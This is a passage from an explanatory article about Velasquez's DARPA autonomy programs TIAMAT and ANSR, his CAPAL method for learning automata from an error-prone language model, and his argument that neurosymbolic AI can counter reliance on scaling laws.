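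The hypothesis also became more moderate. In 2023 DARPA presented diverse, crude simulations as an alternative to realistic ones. The 2025 version combines them with a limited amount of realistic simulation, which would let a system learn general plans efficiently and practice the physical details where they matter.

Noorani and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Joanne Truong and others in which less realistic simulation led to better transfer in robot navigation. This is direct support, but only for one kind of task. Noorani and colleagues also compare TIAMAT with large language models, which can take on a new task after seeing a few examples. That comparison is weaker because language models gained this ability by training on enormous amounts of data, whereas TIAMAT is supposed to reduce the data a system needs.

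### Phases and competitions

DARPA planned two 18-month phases. In Phase 1, the teams would transfer systems from one simulation to another, and in Phase 2, from simulation to real machines. Each phase would end in a competition, and DARPA would use the results of the first to cut the field from six teams to three. But by March 2025, Noorani and colleagues counted 14 teams, though they list only 13 lead institutions. It is unclear how many of them DARPA intended to keep for Phase 2.

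One competition tests whether a robot can understand instructions in an unfamiliar place. Teams train in basic simulators, including the grid world MiniGrid and the physics engine MuJoCo. At the Phase 1 event, they receive new indoor and outdoor environments, a sample instruction and one hour to adapt. The organizers then give the system a new instruction and score that run. In Phase 2, teams would use a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, at an undisclosed location, with eight hours of practice on the terrain. A separate competition, the Indy Autonomous Challenge, uses self-driving race cars to test planning and precise control at high speed.

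The draft scoring rules cover how long a system takes to adapt, whether it finds the right objects and how accurately it reports their positions. One possible measure represents two objects as lists of numbers, a and b, and calculates

(a · b) / (|a| |b|)

This is the cosine of the angle between them, and it is close to 1 when the objects are similar in meaning. A robot that reported a mug when the instruction asked for a wineglass could then earn partial credit.

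These competitions can show which team's system adapts best. To test the hypothesis, DARPA would also need a comparison system trained for the same length of time in one realistic simulator, but Noorani and colleagues do not describe such a system.

### Some of the TIAMAT teams

SRI's project, FLASH, concentrates on what objects are for. A network trained on thousands of pictures of chairs may rely on features such as four legs and a back, and so fail to recognize a recliner. In SRI's *Teaching machines to learn like humans could help autonomous systems*, project leader Susmit Jha (not Sumit Kumar Jha, Velasquez's doctoral adviser) explained that FLASH would learn to classify anything that works as a seat as a chair, even a stack of rocks. The team also plans to use non-monotonic reasoning, in which new facts can overturn earlier conclusions. For example, a robot might assume that doorways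 lead into buildings, then drop that assumption for a doorway full of rubble. Jha hopes to show that such a system can adapt to new and hostile places with much less data.

UCF announced a $1.2 million award to George Atia and Yue Wang for 18 months of work. Both had already written papers with Velasquez, including the 2023 paper on robust decisions. Their TIAMAT project applies a similar idea to transfer from a simulator to a new environment. It builds uncertainty sets around what the system knows about both, then looks for behavior that works across those sets, though choosing them is still difficult. Atia said that most methods either ignore uncertainty or are too cautious.

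GE Research proposed a series of simulators between a crude one and a realistic one, so that a system could adapt in small steps. Duke University's team also planned to turn a robot's experience into equations for a better simulator, using symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data.

### Results and later management

DARPA does not appear to have published results from TIAMAT's first competition. Phase 1 was under way when Noorani and colleagues wrote in March 2025, so on the original schedule it should have ended by September 2026 at the latest. Their paper contains plans but no measurements. DARPA's program page, *Transfer from Imprecise and Abstract Models to Autonomous Technologies*, gives the aims and the two phases, but no results or manager's name.

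In May 2025 the University of Colorado Boulder still described Velasquez as leading DARPA programs on neurosymbolic AI and autonomy. DARPA does not appear to have publicly named a later manager for either program. DARPA (2026) announced on May 20, 2026 that I2O, Velasquez's old office, had become the Information Processing Techniques Office, a name the agency had used in its early decades. If ANSR and TIAMAT stayed in I2O, they are now part of the renamed office, which Patrick Lincoln directs. DARPA's *About the Information Processing Techniques Office* lists assured and energy-efficient AI among the office's current goals.

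DARPA's Defense Sciences Office also runs a separate program on combining learning and reasoning, which Grosof presented in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (February 2026). CLARA is exploratory basic research into ways of combining the two that can provide high assurance.

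## What has he done and argued as a professor at Colorado?

Before he joined DARPA, Velasquez was a visiting scientist and then a visiting professor at the University of Colorado Boulder (CU Boulder), according to ExecutiveBiz. His CV says he became an assistant professor of computer science in August 2022, the month he started at DARPA, so he held both posts for about three years. The only Colorado course listed on the CV is one on neurosymbolic AI from fall 2025. He probably began teaching regularly only as his DARPA term ended.

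### Leaving DARPA

CU Boulder's pages conflict about when he stopped being a DARPA program manager. The article *To 'democratize' AI, make it work more like a human brain*, published on June 5, 2025, says he had been one "until recently". A few months later, *Welcoming Our New Faculty for Fall 2025* described him as still in the job, as does his undated university profile.

According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, Velasquez left DARPA in August 2025. The CV is the best evidence available because it gives exact months and has entries for 2026. A defense conference program, Corinium Intelligence's *2026 presentations* (2026), also lists him without a DARPA post. The fall announcement probably reused an older biography. The June article is harder to explain because it came out two months before the end date on the CV.

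Since August 2025 he has also been chief executive of Neurosymbolic Intelligence, a company he says is creating "the first foundation model for logistics". A foundation model is a large model that users can adapt to many tasks.

His CV also gives details of his government work, including a machine intelligence portfolio of more than $30 million that he managed at AFRL. At DARPA, besides ANSR and TIAMAT, he managed a $5 million program called Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery, and he counts more than $200 million in programs and 67 research teams in all. That total includes $59 million for a program on protecting AI from deception, which DARPA had funded since fiscal year 2020, so it covers work he oversaw but did not start.

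I2O, the office he used to work for, now funds his research. It is paying $300,000 for a project that treats AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, as a series of decisions. His share of a second I2O grant is $125,000.

### Colleagues, students and the field

One of his main collaborators at Colorado is Ashutosh Trivedi, who applies formal methods to reinforcement learning. The two were already writing papers together while Velasquez was at AFRL, and Trivedi hosted a talk by Velasquez at the university in 2022. According to Trivedi's group page, CU Boulder's *Trustworthy Reasoning and Intelligence*, the two have jointly advised the doctoral student Lekai Chen since fall 2023. Chen, who works on language models and formal languages, is one of six doctoral students listed on Velasquez's CV.

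Velasquez has been an associate editor of the journal *IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence* since 2021. He co-founded the Neuro-symbolic Systems (NeuS) conference and joined its steering committee in 2024. At the 2025 meeting, he sat on a panel about whether AI needs symbolic reasoning to generalize reliably.

### Learning rules from an unreliable language model

His earlier reward-shaping method required someone to supply an automaton, a diagram of a task's stages. In *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*, Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2026) tried to obtain one with help from a language model that makes mistakes. Their example is a self-driving car in a city with unfamiliar customs. A designer describes the customs in ordinary language, the language model judges whether sample drives comply, and a simulator searches for drives that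 a proposed automaton classifies incorrectly.

They start from L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. The learner asks a teacher whether a particular sequence follows the rule and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher supplies a counterexample.

One example is the rule that a sequence of a's and b's must contain an even number of a's. The beginnings "b" and "aa" belong to the same stage because, whatever ending is added to both, the resulting sequences either both obey the rule or both break it. The beginnings "a" and "aa" belong to different stages because, with any shared ending, exactly one of the sequences obeys the rule. L* groups beginnings in this way, and each group becomes a stage of the automaton.

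Wrong answers cause errors in the sorting, and repeating a question and taking the majority answer may not help. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, whether binary numbers were divisible by three, repeating each question 30 times. On several questions it was wrong more than half the time. If a model is right only 40% of the time on a question, the majority of 101 answers will be wrong about 98% of the time.

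Their algorithm, CAPAL, instead compares two beginnings across many endings. Suppose the model gets a share η of all questions wrong. Two beginnings that belong together will then receive different answers for a share

2η(1 − η)

of the endings, because the answers differ only when exactly one is wrong. With η = 0.2, that is 32%. CAPAL adds a margin for chance,

√( ln(2/α) / 2m )

where m is the number of endings and α is the risk of error that the user accepts. For 100 endings and α = 0.05 the margin is about 14 percentage points, so CAPAL separates two beginnings if their answers differ more than about 46% of the time. The answers for "a" and "aa" should differ 68% of the time, well above the threshold.

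When the checker finds a counterexample, that result overrides the model's answer. Chen and colleagues proved that CAPAL converges to the correct automaton and reported that it needed substantially fewer questions on several benchmarks. They also tried having the language model write a short program that answers all the membership questions, which requires only one call to the model.

The proof assumes a perfect checker. In the driving example, a simulator can show that an automaton is wrong, but failing to find a counterexample doesn't show that it is right. The threshold calculation also assumes that errors on different sequences are independent. If a model misjudged all long sequences in the same way, the comparisons would be less informative.

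### The case against relying on scale

CAPAL uses a language model to build something symbolic. Velasquez has also argued more broadly that symbols could make such models much smaller. *Neurosymbolic AI as an antithesis to scaling laws* (Velasquez, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025), an opinion article published in *PNAS Nexus* on May 20, 2025, presents this argument and draws on other researchers' experiments. His seven co-authors came from the University of Texas at Austin, Carnegie Mellon, Vanderbilt and Johns Hopkins, and included Sandeep Neema, who had managed ANSR before Velasquez. The article cites ANSR as an example of public investment in the field.

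Scaling laws are observed patterns in how AI models improve as data, computing power and parameters (a network's adjustable numbers) grow. Velasquez and colleagues object mainly to the cost. They cite an estimate that Google's Gemini Ultra cost $191 million to train, and university researchers can't afford to train such models. They also compare AI with computer chips, whose transistor counts doubled about every two years. For decades, each transistor's power use fell at a similar rate, so a chip's power per unit of area stayed roughly constant. AI models have been doubling in size about every six months without a similar offsetting gain in efficiency, and Velasquez and colleagues propose symbolic methods as a way to provide one.

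Training a network means changing its parameters in small steps that reduce an error score. If the score is the height of a landscape, training is a walk downhill. Small steps work well on smooth ground, but on sharp ground a small step can change the score abruptly, and training may end with poor parameters. According to Velasquez and colleagues, today's models need so much data and so many parameters partly to smooth the landscape.

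They propose alternating between two kinds of computation. A small network learns on the smooth parts. When it reaches a sharp region, the system translates what the network has learned into symbols, a step they call lifting. It reasons with the symbols to get past the sharp region, then projects the result back into the network, which continues learning.

Methods for each translation already exist. Researchers can put a rule into a network by adding a penalty for breaking it. Suppose a driving network gives a 0.9 probability that the light is red and, independently, a 0.5 probability that the car should go. The chance of breaking the rule "stop at red" is 0.45, and a common penalty, −ln(1 − 0.45), is 0.60. If training lowers the probability of going to 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.09. In the other direction, researchers can force some of a network's internal values to be 0 or 1. Ten such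 values have 1,024 possible combinations, which an algorithm can use as an alphabet to extract an automaton.

The article reports no experiment on the complete loop. It also doesn't explain how a system would choose symbols that lead past a given obstacle, which may be the hardest part. Its best argument that the combination can work is an analogy with human learning. A new driver follows explicit rules, such as staying two seconds behind the car in front, and these help keep the driver safe until experience makes good driving automatic.

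### Small models against large ones

Velasquez and colleagues support the efficiency claim with comparisons from 2022 to 2024, all against models that newer ones have since surpassed. In one, researchers used GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020, to generate common-sense facts, then trained a model 100 times smaller on them. The small model did better than GPT-3 at common-sense reasoning, but the authors acknowledge that methods of this kind require someone to train the large model first.

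Another comparison involves Ctrl-G, a system that makes a language model's text meet logical constraints. It trains a hidden Markov model, a simpler statistical model, to imitate the language model. The hidden Markov model can then estimate the chance that a text will meet the constraints. Suppose the text must include "harbor", and the language model gives "mountain" a 70% chance of being the next word and "sea" 30%. If the chance of meeting the constraint is 10% after "mountain" and 80% after "sea", multiplying each word's two probabilities and rescaling the results to total 100% raises "sea" to 77%.

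Ctrl-G combined a 7-billion-parameter language model with a 2-billion-parameter hidden Markov model. It beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by more than 30% in a study where people judged the quality of the text and whether it met the constraints. The study tested what Ctrl-G was built to do, so it doesn't show that a small model can replace a large one in general.

The strongest example is a system that predicts how a vehicle will move off-road. It builds the conservation laws of physics into a network, so it does not need to start from a large model. It matched the best existing system with 1% of the training data, 0.1% of the training time and 96.9% fewer parameters. That makes it about 32 times smaller, although the article later cites the same study for a hundredfold difference. The method works because physicists already know the equations, and nobody has a comparable set for a task like writing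 a legal brief.

CU Boulder went further in its June article, saying that neurosymbolic AI could shrink the size and cost of AI platforms "thousands of times over". Most of the size reductions in the journal article are 20- to 100-fold, on narrow tasks.

### Brains and electricity

The article also argues from biology. A brain runs on about 20 watts, which over 18 years comes to 3.15 megawatt-hours. Training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours, or about 400 times as much.

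The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison favors the brain because eighteen years of learning produce one educated person, while a company can copy a trained model and serve millions of people with it. GPT-3's training energy divided among a million users is about 1.3 kilowatt-hours each, which a brain uses in less than three days. A full comparison would also include the electricity a model uses to answer questions, which grows with every user. The brain shows that learning from far less data is physically possible, but not that adding symbols to a neural network is the way to achieve it.

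### The bitter lesson

The main opposing view comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". In Velasquez and colleagues' summary, Sutton argues that general methods that use growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built on human expertise. They give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go without human examples and outperformed programs that had used them.

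AlphaGo played "move 37", a famous move that surprised human experts, against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The article mistakenly credits the move to AlphaGo Zero, a later program. The correction supports the article's argument, because AlphaGo had first learned from human games and that knowledge didn't prevent the discovery.

Their counterexample is AlphaStar, a program that learned the video game StarCraft II from 987,000 recorded games by strong human players. A version without the human strategies did much worse and lost even to amateurs. This shows that human knowledge can be valuable, but recorded games are data, not symbols or rules. Large language models also learn from records of what people have done, so AlphaStar is weak evidence for neurosymbolic AI in particular.

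Velasquez's position has been less absolute than some of his titles, such as "Refuting the Bitter Lesson", which he used for talks in 2024. The 2025 article concedes that AlphaStar doesn't invalidate Sutton's view, since more training might have made up the difference, and says that scale and symbols complement each other. It argues more narrowly that scaling isn't possible in some settings, such as on small devices with little power and in fields with little data. In *How large language models need symbolism*, Deng and Li (2025) similarly argued that scaling works only where data are abundant, but they denied that it had reached its limit.

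### The argument in 2026

In the article's most ambitious claim, Velasquez and colleagues cited studies of models up to OpenAI's o1, from 2024, to argue that such models learn statistical patterns rather than how to reason, and that scaling alone might not produce rigorous reasoning. Belle and Marcus (2026) still argued along these lines in March 2026 in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, pointing to large models' persistent problems with reliable symbolic reasoning.

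Later results have made much of that evidence outdated. Large models kept improving through 2026 and solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, which they couldn't have done by repeating known answers. Lean, a program that checks every logical step, has verified versions of several of the proofs.

Lean is a symbolic system, so these results also support part of Velasquez's case. A neural network proposes a proof, and a symbolic program accepts or rejects it. The 2025 article recommended a similar method, training networks with feedback from formal verification. But the proofs came from the leading companies' large models, so they don't support the prediction that symbols will make such models unnecessary. Mathematics also suits this method unusually well, because Lean can check a proof completely. No program can check a drone's flight across a city that completely, because nobody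 can write down everything that might happen there.

Networks may also develop symbols without help. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, Smolensky (2026) replaced the process by which a network forms its internal representations with an equation that describes a symbolic structure, and the network's behavior stayed largely the same. This held for small networks that handle lists and for large language models working on arithmetic, logic, code and language. Changing the symbolic structure inside a language model also changed its behavior in predictable ways. If training on data produces such structures, engineers have less reason to add them by hand, though extracting them could still make a model easier to check.

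The efficiency claim has some new support. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program they built, with no neural network, to solve ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require working out a rule from a few examples. On its own, the program solved 13.33% of the public test puzzles for $0.000035 each. Case and Danger put this on a par with the top three contest entries of 2025, at less than a five-thousandth of the cost, though those entries faced a different, private set of puzzles. Combined with the previous year's winning neural system, the program scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.
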